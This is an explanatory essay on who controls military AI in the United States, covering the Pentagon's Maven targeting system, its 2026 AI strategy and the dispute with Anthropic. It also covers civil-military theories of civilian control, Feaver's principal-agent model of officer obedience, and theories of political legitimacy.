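# Civilian and military control of advanced AI in national security: oversight, legitimacy and misuse

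## Who decides how AI is used in national security

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance images, draft plans, propose targets, steer drones and write routine documents. In a democracy, the authority to do these things passes from elected politicians through a defence ministry to officers and the people they command. But private companies outside this chain of command build the most capable AI systems. The United States has the fullest public record of how this works. In 2025 and 2026 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) introduced commercial AI throughout its ranks, used it in a war against Iran and had a public dispute with one of its suppliers.

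### Kinds of military AI

The term "military AI" covers very different systems. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about it go wrong because valid objections to one type of system often don't apply to another.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT series. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the American government's uses of Claude include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

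A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends actions, such as striking a particular target, for a person who formally decides. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s. Early ones relied on elaborate handwritten decision trees, while recent ones learn patterns from large datasets. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. It merges satellite, drone and intelligence feeds on a single map and, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), has three core functions: generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage afterwards.

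*Code, Command, and Conflict*, from a study group at Harvard's Belfer Center, defines lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without needing real-time supervision by a human operator. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event said that American forces had used some of their new autonomous weapons in the Iran war, but the word "autonomous" alone does not show whether a person approved a given strike.

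An AI agent is a model that carries out a task of several steps by itself, usually by operating other software. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) set up a project called Agent Network to develop agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Agent Network is a development project, so it is evidence of the department's intentions more than of its current practice.

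One type of system can also contain another. Claude has worked within Maven, but Defense One describes it as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps to synchronize the other modules. Maven's damage assessment and data fusion predate chatbots. The claim that Claude picked the targets is therefore different from the claim that Maven generated them, and only the second has much evidence to support it.

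### Fielding a targeting system, from Congress to the operator

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect and tag objects in more surveillance footage than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew under pressure from its employees and Palantir took over. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

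Congress formally has the first say because it appropriates the money, but the Maven Smart System was well under way before it had its own budget line. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract with a ceiling of $480 million in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a "program of record" by the end of September. That status brings a dedicated funding line and a place in the five-year defence plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). Congress can refuse the money, forbid a use by law, hold hearings and send auditors, but it does not vote on targets.

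Congress also has to authorize some organisations, though this requirement may be less binding than it seems. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts, and a unified command of that kind needs a statute. But planners quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) say that if Congress passes no legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

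The president commands the armed forces and can overrule anyone below him. He sets the direction through executive orders, such as the one that made American dominance in AI a national policy, and he chooses senior commanders. He does not have to approve individual systems. Feinberg, for example, signed the Maven order.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, decide which AI systems the department adopts, how fast, and which office supervises them. Feinberg's order moved administration and oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. It also made the undersecretary for research and engineering the "authorizing official", who accepts the security risk of running the system on military networks. Two months earlier, Hegseth had told the same undersecretary to set up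 a board to remove obstacles to AI. One official is therefore responsible for both the system's security and the speed of its adoption, which makes it easier to act but leaves less room for independent review.

Below them, the acquisition staff and the programme office turn the order into contracts, tests and user accounts. They can demand documents from the supplier, withhold payment or take the system off the network. Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A former senior defence official told the same outlet that such a rush probably leaves security flaws.

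A combatant commander, who directs the forces in one region, decides what to strike. Defense One reports the journalist Shashank Joshi's description of the process. The commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a no-strike list of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which the operations staff use to write the orders that send out aircraft. Maven shortens some of these stages. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, said that AI tools turn hours or days of work into seconds but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," DefenseScoop reported.

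Cooper's claim is about speed, not accuracy. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or improved targeting. A rise in deaths after Maven arrived does not prove that it caused them, but the burden of proof lies with the officials who promise precision.

The last person in the chain is the operator. In a public demonstration in March 2026, the head of the AI office, Cameron Stanley, turned an object on the map into a "detection" with three mouse clicks, moved it into a workflow and picked from several proposed ways to strike it. Operators can reject the software's proposals, but they see mainly what it displays. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, among the standard objections to such systems. Stanley has credited Maven with helping American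 forces to hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, but the average doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target.

One of the strikes in that war killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. The published facts show that human approval offers little protection when the record being approved is wrong. They don't establish Defense One's broader conclusion that targeting had outpaced verification, because an outdated database entry can mislead a slow staff as well as a fast one.

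Human operators may also have a smaller role. Haqqin.az's *У Пентагона новая доктрина* reports that Bloomberg saw a revised targeting doctrine, which foresees a shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them under human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's current AI does not select and strike targets autonomously.

The developer, meaning the company that trains a model and supplies it to the government, cannot authorize any of this. Amodei accepts that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions." A developer may also know very little about how its model is used. After reports that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had not discussed the model's use in specific operations with the department. A developer's influence comes earlier, when it trains the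 model and negotiates the contract. It can also decline to sell, though this can have consequences. After a dispute over terms of use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on security grounds.

The controller of an AI system is the person or body whose instructions it follows and who can change, restrict or switch it off. No single person or body involved with Maven meets this whole definition. Commanders and operators give the instructions, the programme office can restrict access or shut the system down, and Palantir's engineers and the model developers make most of the changes.

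Accountability, unlike control, means having to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose sanctions or removal. A commander answers to the secretary, who answers to the president and, through hearings and budgets, to Congress. The president answers to voters. Palantir answers to the Pentagon under its contract and to its shareholders. Control and accountability can be separated. A developer whose update alters a model's behaviour has some control over military work but does not answer to the public for the results. An operator who approves a target from a record he cannot check may have to answer for an error he could not have prevented.

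Officials are also less obliged to explain their decisions to the public than to others in government. When DefenseScoop asked about the Maven transition, Palantir referred its questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. Officials may still explain themselves to Congress in private, but voters can't check whether they do.

### A capability that the state did not build

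By contrast, the American government paid for the first nuclear weapons, directed the work and owned the result. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put fissile material and the plants that made it under public ownership. Contractors ran many of the sites, but no company could sell a bomb, withhold one or offer a version to the public, and the government held the designs as well as the authority over the weapons.

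The state buys frontier AI from private companies. The Harvard study group finds that these firms lead at every stage of production, from chips to trained models, and that national security increasingly depends on their "innovation, ethical standards, and business decisions." Companies also build fighter jets, but they build them for governments, to the military's specifications. The Pentagon buys AI models that developers design mostly for civilian customers and replace every few months with versions that can behave differently.

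AI models are also harder to inspect. Training produces a model's behaviour as billions of numbers that nobody can read like a blueprint, so a buyer would have to rely on tests even with full disclosure. In practice, disclosure is partial. Pentagon guidance of October 2026 lets acquisition officials ask suppliers about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, but the purpose is to check whether language models are truthful and politically neutral, not whether they are safe in a targeting system. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) quotes the guidance as saying that what a contractor can provide depends on "its relationship with the LLM developer itself", so a reseller may not have the information officials ask for.

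The Pentagon is trying to apply part of the nuclear arrangement to AI. Harper reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, told the conference that the department wants Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a set of secure data centres that the government would own and contractors would run. The United States has long organised its nuclear weapons laboratories this way. But companies would still own the AI models.

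### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth signed the strategy that created Agent Network on 9 January 2026. In six pages addressed to the Pentagon's leadership, the combatant commanders and the defence agencies, he directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force "across all components, from front to back." Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting projects". Another, GenAI.mil, is meant to put leading commercial models in the hands of three million military and civilian personnel. The Department of War attached dates to most of the orders:

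| Time allowed | Order |
|---|---|
| 7 days | Any office that refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal to the undersecretary for research and engineering |
| 30 days (8 February) | Each military department, command and agency names at least three AI projects of its own; service chiefs and combatant commanders appoint an AI integration lead |
| 60 days (10 March) | Components submit plans for hiring AI specialists |
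| 90 days (9 April) | The AI office sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for purchases |
| 180 days (8 July) | The undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment puts "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, into contracts for AI services |
| Six months (9 July) | The seven projects give their first demonstrations |

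Some orders have no end date. The AI office, which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, must arrange for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from statute, since the secretary can suspend the department's own rules but not laws passed by Congress. Each of the seven projects has a "single accountable leader", who must submit monthly reports that focus on how quickly the project deploys and updates systems. A leader could meet that standard with a system that works badly. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do.

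Earlier policy put more emphasis on ethics. In its 2018 AI strategy, the Department of Defense promised to lead in using AI "in a lawful and ethical manner". It adopted five ethical principles in 2020, including traceability and the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves, and added six tenets of "responsible AI" in 2021. Hegseth titled his passage on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and told the department to use models free of developers' policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) observed that he left out ethics.

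Hegseth did not, however, repeal the older documents by name. He told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, and he did not mention Directive 3000.09, the standing policy on human judgement in autonomous weapons. Defense One expected commanders to read the result in different ways. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, was still measuring Pentagon projects against the 2021 tenets. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, said of their force in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". Hegseth's strategy is also a memo, so a later secretary could withdraw it with a signature, although contracts signed under it would keep their terms until someone renegotiated them.

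## What civilian control of the military means, and what AI changes

Hegseth's strategy is itself an example of civilian control, because a political appointee told generals and admirals how to buy and use software and they had to comply. Civilian control is the rule that political leaders who are not soldiers decide when and how to use military force, and that the armed forces obey them. It is hard to secure because a force strong enough to defeat a foreign enemy could also defy its own government.

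American officers have never staged a coup, so American scholars mostly study quieter kinds of defiance. Feaver and Kohn (2021) write that almost every defense secretary since the 1940s has taken office worried that the military had gained too much influence under his predecessor, even though the record of civilian control is unbroken. Their article, *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, which the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, attributes this to politicians and officers having different ideas of who should decide what.

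### Should civilians leave military matters to soldiers?

American officers still learn the political scientist Samuel Huntington's account of civilian control as the normal one. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), he contrasted two ways of keeping an army obedient. Under subjective control, civilians make the military share the values of whichever group holds power. Huntington thought this dangerous because rival groups would then compete to control the army. Under objective control, civilians give officers their own area of authority, and the officers stay out of politics in return. Elected leaders decide whom to fight, when, and with what budget, while officers decide how to fight.

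Huntington expected objective control to produce a military that was both more obedient and better at fighting. But according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver found that by many of Huntington's own indicators American civilians never adopted objective control during the Cold War, and the United States prevailed anyway. Kasurak (2020), in *Huntington in Canada*, argues that subjective control triumphed in Canada, although the Canadian forces had pressed for objective control since 1963. Canada has had no coup, but civilian control is easier to maintain in a safe country with a small army. Contrary to Huntington's intent, many American officers have also concluded from his book that they may insist on civilians taking their advice, as the Ashbrook Center (2007) complains.

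A deeper problem is where to draw the line between policy and fighting. Feaver and Kohn hold that it lies wherever civilian leaders say it does, and that changes in technology can move it. With targeting software, for example, someone has to decide how confident a system must be before it flags a building as a target, and how old a database entry may be before an analyst has to check it again. These decisions affect how many civilians die, which a president may have to defend in public, even though an engineer would call them settings and an officer would probably call them tactics. In *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963), Huntington described an earlier change, writing that the large standing forces of the Cold War had required new methods of civilian control.

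The sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that soldiers and civilians could stay so far apart. In a study from the late 1950s, which Air & Space Forces Magazine excerpted, he argued that technology was "civilianizing" the armed forces. Complex weapons need civilian technicians to develop and maintain them, and officers whose main job is to deter wars have to think about politics. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960) he proposed that the military become a "constabulary force", always ready to act but "committed to the minimum use of force", in the definition the Australian Army Research Centre quotes. Janowitz relied on shared values to keep such a force obedient. Its officers would be politically aware, belong to the society around them and make decisions with civilians.

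Janowitz's remarks on technicians describe Maven, with its Palantir engineers, rather well. He also thought the trend had a limit. Soldiers have to keep fighting after the first exchange of fire, so the military would always have the commander as its ideal, not the engineer. That reasoning seems to apply less to an analyst who approves targets on a screen far from the front.

Huntington and Janowitz both depend on the officer's professionalism. In *Supreme Command* (2002), the political scientist Eliot Cohen gave more of the responsibility to politicians. He studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion as war leaders. In the Hoover Institution's summary, all four prodded their generals continually and often exasperated them. They learned enough detail to ask uncomfortable questions. But according to the Ashbrook Center's *It is Always Right to Probe*,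 none dictated to his subordinates, and all promoted men who disagreed with them. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue," in which both sides speak bluntly and the politician has the final word.

Cohen chose four leaders who won their wars, so his cases can't show how often civilian probing goes wrong. The Iraq war is the obvious counterexample. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki told the Senate that stabilising Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers", and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy dismissed the estimate. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, calls the two civilians egregiously wrong, but adds that some research disputes Shinseki's figure too. The Claremont Review of Books quotes Cohen accepting that his book had played some role in shaping views of civil-military relations before the war. But Cohen advised leaders to hold a dialogue with their generals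 as well as question them, so Rumsfeld's dismissal of the estimate may only show what happens when a leader ignores half of that advice.

Feaver and Kohn defend civilian authority without claiming that civilians are wiser. Voters choose politicians and can remove them, and the law gives politicians the power to decide, including what Feaver and Kohn call "a right to be wrong".

The strike on the girls' school in Minab shows why the disagreement between Huntington and Cohen matters. Huntington would leave the target database to the military professionals, while Cohen would have the defense secretary ask how old its oldest entries are and who last checked them. The secretary could not have asked this about each of 13,000 targets, but he could have asked about the procedure for checking them. Cohen's view is more persuasive here because the published facts point to an outdated record. Asking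 about the procedure takes little time and does not involve the secretary in choosing targets.

### Feaver's model of obedience

Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, explains why officers obey civilians by treating the two as principal and agent. Civilians, the principal, delegate tasks to officers, the agent, who often have different aims and better information. In this account, whether officers obey depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. Feaver calls obedience "working" and deviation "shirking", though shirking need not involve laziness. A general who works eighteen hours a day for a policy the president has rejected is shirking, and so is one who leaks a plan or deliberately delays it.

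In its simplest form, the model predicts that an agent will follow instructions when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from deviating.

Suppose, for example, that a commander would gain 10 by quietly widening a target list beyond his instructions, and would lose 40 if civilians caught and punished him. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is 8, which is less than the gain, so he deviates. If the chance is 50%, the expected penalty is 20, so he complies. The expected penalty equals the gain when the chance of detection is 25%.

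Civilians also have to weigh whether monitoring is worthwhile, because it takes staff, time and goodwill. Suppose the wider target list would leave the president 15 points worse off, but using enough inspectors to prevent it would leave him 20 points worse off. He would do better to tolerate the deviation.

Civilians also don't always punish the officers they catch. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two clear cases of insubordination: Douglas MacArthur's in the Korean War and Colin Powell's in 1992 and 1993, when he blocked Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Harry Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Clinton kept Powell on. If civilians punish only two in five of the deviations they detect, then even 50% detection yields an expected penalty of 8, and the commander in the example deviates again.

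Most officers are not this calculating. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, amends the theory to account for the culture of each armed service. The calculation can include this by subtracting 5 from the commander's gain for the self-respect he loses through disloyalty. His net gain then falls from 10 to 5, and he complies even at a 20% chance of detection. Neither the threat of punishment nor self-respect works this way on an AI model, which has no pension to lose or comrades to disappoint, so civilians have to control it through the people who train, test and instruct it.

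### How AI changes the numbers

AI could raise the chance of detection. A digital targeting system can log which proposals an operator saw, which one he approved and exactly when, whereas a conversation in a headquarters may leave no trace. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) studied an earlier generation of monitoring technology and expected officers who felt they were losing autonomy to bargain more over how many resources the president would commit to a crisis. Closer monitoring would then shift some of the friction to an earlier stage, when a general can say the job needs twice the troops.

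A log deters misuse only if someone reads it. Reviewing the 13,000 targets struck in Iran at one hour each would take one inspector more than six working years. If inspectors instead sampled one target in twenty and caught every deviation in the sample, the chance of detection would be 5% and the commander's expected penalty only 2. The penalty would have to rise above 200 to deter him. Software could review the records first, but civilians would then be relying on one model to check how another was used.

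Other features of AI lower the chance of detection. In War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, the political scientist Risa Brooks argues that AI widens the information gap between officers and civilians and so creates new opportunities for shirking. Officials without technical training will struggle to question a plan that rests on a machine's output, and they may suspect officers of using that output to avoid scrutiny. The officers may not understand the output either. The programme office then has to refer a congressional committee's question to the contractor, who may have to refer it to the developer of the underlying model, and the committee may still not get an answer.

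This opacity also weakens the incentive to obey, because obedient officers may be punished too. Suppose the chance of detection is 50% again, but civilians often can't tell an officer's deviation from a software error, so an officer who follows every instruction still has a 30% chance of the same penalty. Deviating now adds only 20 percentage points to his risk. With a penalty of 40, that raises his expected penalty by 8, which is less than the 10 he gains, so he deviates. Civilians could restore obedience by raising the penalty above 50, but innocent officers would then be punished more harshly. Keeping better records of what the software did would be a fairer solution.

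The gain from deviating may also grow. Risa Brooks expects commanders to accept more risk than civilians in handing decisions to machines, because commanders see the military advantage while civilians worry about the political consequences. Commanders are more tempted to deviate when an enemy automates faster. If a commander's gain rises from 10 to 25, a 50% chance of losing 40 no longer deters him, because the gain now exceeds the expected loss of 20.

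Whether AI makes officers easier or harder to control therefore depends a good deal on how civilians buy and run it. Its logs help civilians if someone outside the command reads them and the contract requires the supplier to explain them. Without those arrangements, civilians mainly get a system that is fast and opaque.

### Advice from machines

Cohen's dialogue requires politicians to judge what generals tell them, and AI could change both sides of that conversation. Echevarria fears that it will strengthen the generals. Politicians can overrule military advice today because it is opinion, even when it draws on long experience. If officers could support their advice with AI analysis of past wars, exercises and simulations, overruling them would become politically dangerous. The president would keep the legal right to decide but might stop using it. Rumsfeld, for instance, would have found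 it harder to dismiss Shinseki's estimate if a respected database had supported it.

Echevarria calls his article speculative, and its weak point is the assumption that such analysis would predict wars well. He compares it to the analytics that West Point's football team consults before deciding whether to go for it on fourth down. But football teams face thousands of fourth downs under the same rules, while a country fights few wars and no two are alike. The more likely danger is that a general could gain authority from a forecast that hasn't been shown to be reliable.

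Civilians can also buy their own analysis. Feaver and Kohn describe a long-standing complaint that officers present a single course of action as their "best military advice", which leaves politicians who wanted several options feeling trapped. A defense secretary could instead ask an AI system for alternatives, or for the weakest assumption in a plan, without going through the officer corps. Echevarria counters that each side would then try to outdo the other's analytics, and that the company selling the best forecasts would become a third voice in the dialogue between civilians and officers. The second opinion may also simply repeat the first if the secretary and the commander both use Maven with data from the same intelligence agencies.

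The same tools let civilians interfere in the details of operations. Risa Brooks imagines a naval commander telling an AI system to "protect the carrier", an order that would bypass the subordinates who now organise the defence. A defense secretary with access to the same map could reach further down the chain of command and alter a single strike. Feaver and Kohn say the president and the secretary have the right to micromanage, while other civilians may ask for information but not issue orders. Micromanaging would still often be unwise. The leaders Cohen describes questioned their generals but left them to command. A secretary who changes targets on a screen cuts out the people closest to the facts, who are most likely to notice that a building is a school.

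### Does military AI still depend on people?

All four theories assume that civilians exercise control through human subordinates, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a reason to think this will continue. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) starts from the economic point that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what an image shows or which word comes next. Lindsay distinguishes it from judgement, which means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. For example, predicting rain is not enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because that also depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

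Automated prediction is useful only with good data and clear aims, and Lindsay argues that both depend on stable institutions with common standards and agreed rules. War undermines these conditions because enemies deceive each other and change their methods, and governments quarrel over what they are fighting for. He concludes that automation will work best in military work that most resembles peacetime office work, such as logistics and administration. He also expects armies that adopt AI to rely more on people, who have to maintain the data, repair the systems and keep deciding what to predict.

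One precedent dates from the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. He objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, and that a battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time to repair it.

If Lindsay is right, civilians will still have people to instruct and hold responsible. He thinks machines lack judgement about which outcomes matter, and that judgement is also the part of war that politicians claim for themselves. But he expects military organisations to grow more complicated, which would make them harder to supervise.

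Some of Lindsay's analysis is now out of date. He joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, but by 2026 Maven was speeding up parts of the Iran campaign. He treated AI as prediction, which describes the Pentagon's planned agents less well. He also said that machine learning handles long chains of reasoning from background knowledge badly, but newer models are much better at them.

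Lindsay's explanation of where military AI works has held up better than his forecast that it would disappoint. Targeting is one of the most bureaucratic activities in war, full of databases, lists and forms, so his theory would predict that Maven spread there first. The Minab strike also fits his theory, since the known failure was in the data.

### Does civilian control address the right danger?

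Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown University law professor who has held senior posts in the Pentagon, thinks the debate has become too narrow. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025), she observes that worry about the military rests on the old assumption that only the military has the means to coerce a whole country. Hackers, very rich individuals and civilian agencies now have such means too. Elon Musk limited what Ukraine's forces could do when he declined to provide his Starlink satellite service for a planned attack in Crimea. In 2025 his small team at the so-called Department of Government Efficiency took control of federal payroll and personnel systems and used AI tools to help choose what to cut. The team made agencies, universities and contractors comply without using force.

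Brooks adds that the line between soldier and civilian has blurred even in the use of violence. The CIA carries out drone strikes, and private contractors guard convoys and maintain weapons. Presidents have sometimes chosen among these forces in ways that avoided reporting to Congress. A country could therefore have perfect civilian control of its uniformed services and still have little democratic control over its use of force.

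Brooks herself grants that the traditional threats "also loom large". Donald Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles in June 2025, and a military can bomb thousands of targets in a month, which no hacker or billionaire can do. Her examples show that civilian control is not enough to protect a democracy, but they don't show that it is unnecessary.

Her argument is stronger against a loose use of the word "civilian". A Palantir engineer who changes how Maven ranks targets is a civilian, but his influence is not civilian control, because in that phrase "civilian" refers to a political office with authority over the armed forces. Feaver and Kohn describe officers who accept civilian control in principle but object that a particular official is "the wrong civilian". They think this complaint is often mistaken when the president has asked that official to oversee the military.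 It would be correct if an engineer tried to give orders. So the growing number of civilians who build and run military AI does not by itself bring the military under closer civilian control, and may weaken that control.

### Civilian control without democracy

A civilian autocrat also controls his army. Joseph Stalin, a party official, purged the Red Army's high command in 1937 and the army obeyed him. In China today, the armed forces answer to the Communist Party. Huntington's theory allows for this. Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* quotes his view that professional officers will serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state." Their obedience therefore depends on which group's authority is legitimate, and officers can't settle that question through professional skill.

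Democratic control also requires the government to answer to voters. Air University's primer describes the public delegating authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. Feaver and Kohn call the electorate the ultimate principal. Officers can fully obey a government that voters no longer control. Rosa Brooks notes that Trump removed a long list of senior officers in 2025 and concludes that civilians were "most assuredly controlling the military". She also warns that if he used troops to suppress political protest, it would show that civilian control does not guarantee democracy.

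Feaver's inequality also applies to politicians, with the president as the agent and the voters as the principal. A president who wants to use AI in a way that voters would reject has something to gain and risks losing an election, but secrecy keeps the chance of detection low. Logs that help a defense secretary catch a disobedient general don't help voters catch the secretary if no one beyond him sees them.

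Better monitoring can weaken democratic control because it helps whoever is in charge. An autocrat could use the same records to find officers who hesitate over his orders, including unlawful orders they have a duty to refuse. Lindsay expects AI to be especially useful to governments that already combine surveillance and censorship with strong internal security forces. The American Constitution divides authority over the military between the president and Congress so that neither controls it alone. A monitoring system that reports only to the president's appointees strengthens his control of the armed forces but leaves Congress no better informed.

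## Legitimacy: what entitles someone to decide

In his theory of military obedience, Huntington assumes that some civilian group has legitimate authority. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, describe the question of legitimacy as why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. Legitimacy is the right to decide, so a defense secretary has legitimate authority over a targeting system if the choice to use it is properly his. Officers and citizens then have a reason to accept his choice even when they would have chosen differently.

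The right to decide is different from legality, effectiveness and popularity. Suppose a Palantir engineer sees that Maven has marked a clinic as a barracks, and quietly deletes it from the target list. He saves lives, most people would applaud him, and if his contract lets him correct the database, he may not have broken a rule. But nobody gave him the right to choose what American forces strike. A president may have the right to choose a targeting system even if it works badly and most voters dislike it.

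Legality is the hardest of these to separate from legitimacy, because in a working democracy the law settles who may decide. But an action can be legal without being legitimate when the lawmakers lack the right to rule. A government that cancels elections and then passes a statute allowing it to track its opponents with AI acts lawfully under that statute, but the statute can't give the government a right to rule that it didn't already have.

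Legitimate decisions can also be unjust. John Rawls thought that legitimacy demands less than justice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), while Philip Pettit holds that a state can be illegitimate if it imposes a just order in the wrong way. Critics of military AI can therefore object separately that a government chose badly and that it had no right to choose. A better weapon would address only the first objection.

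### A right to rule and a belief in one

Political theorists call a government legitimate in the normative sense if it has a right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people believe it does. The sociologist Max Weber traced that belief to tradition, a leader's charisma and trust in legal rules. A sergeant might obey the president because American soldiers always have, because he admires this particular president, or because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief.

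The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (Scharpf 2007) that without this belief, governments would need extensive and expensive controls to make people accept unwelcome decisions. In Feaver's terms, the belief reduces what an officer gains from deviating.

But propaganda can produce the same belief. An autocrat who controls the news may be legitimate in Weber's sense and still have no right to rule. The political theorist David Beetham tried to connect the two senses by arguing that power is legitimate when its holders can justify it in terms of the people's own beliefs. A popular president who used AI to spy on the opposition would still fail this test if voters believed in fair elections.

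### Authorization, procedure and results

If belief is not enough, the right to decide must come from somewhere else. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) drew two possible sources from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people, which he calls input, and for the people, which he calls output. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) added "throughput", the quality of the process between the two. Both were writing about the European Union, where officials make many decisions at a distance from voters, as they do in a defence ministry.

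Input legitimacy comes from authorization, meaning that binding decisions should originate in the real preferences of the people they bind. In the United States, this happens through elections for president and Congress. The standard objection is that a majority can authorize something terrible. Scharpf cites Nazi Germany and Bosnia, and concludes that majority rule binds a minority only if the majority takes the minority's welfare into account. A popular vote to use military surveillance tools against an unpopular religious group would not meet that condition.

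Military AI raises a further problem for input legitimacy, because it does most of its harm abroad. Scharpf gives the economic example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where no voter had authorized it to do so. The families in Minab had no vote in American elections either. An election can give a president the right to command his forces and spend his citizens' taxes, but any right to kill people in another country has to rest on something else, chiefly the law of war.

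Output legitimacy comes from results. Governments earn obedience by solving problems that people can't solve alone, such as defending the country, and by respecting limits that protect individuals and minorities. But doing something well does not give anyone the right to do it. If Anthropic or Palantir built a system that chose targets better than any general, the company would not acquire the right to command the army. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the general objection to David Estlund and others, who say that defenders of such theories confuse knowledge with authority. Joseph Raz replies that the objection shows only that knowledge is not sufficient for authority, and that it may still be necessary. His reply is reasonable and would count against a secretary who fields a system without reading the test results, but it would not transfer the secretary's authority to someone who had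 read them.

Throughput legitimacy comes from procedure. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judge a process by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to outside groups. At the Pentagon, such procedures would include independent testing, legal review and hearings at which outside experts can testify. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) of the National Defense University take a similar approach. They want a person to evaluate what an AI system proposes and an archive to record the system's outputs and the operator's inputs, and they say that "operational legitimacy" depends on human judgement. Their proposal would show who approved a strike, but not whether anyone with the right to authorize the system had done so.

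Jens Steffek, a political scientist whom Schmidt and Wood discuss, doubts that throughput, the quality of the decision-making procedure, is a separate source of legitimacy. Officials could follow every procedure perfectly and still produce a weapon that no voter wanted and that doesn't work. Schmidt and Wood largely concede this. They report that scholars often let good results make up for weak participation, or strong participation for poor results, but that good procedure can't replace either. Bad procedure, however, can discredit both. If the Pentagon rigs a test, Congress's vote to fund the weapon loses much of its legitimacy, because members voted on false information.

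### An elected president who bypasses Congress

Suppose Congress refuses to fund a system that selects and strikes targets without human approval. The president takes the money from another programme and deploys the system anyway. He argues that tens of millions of people voted for him and that nobody elected the officials who object.

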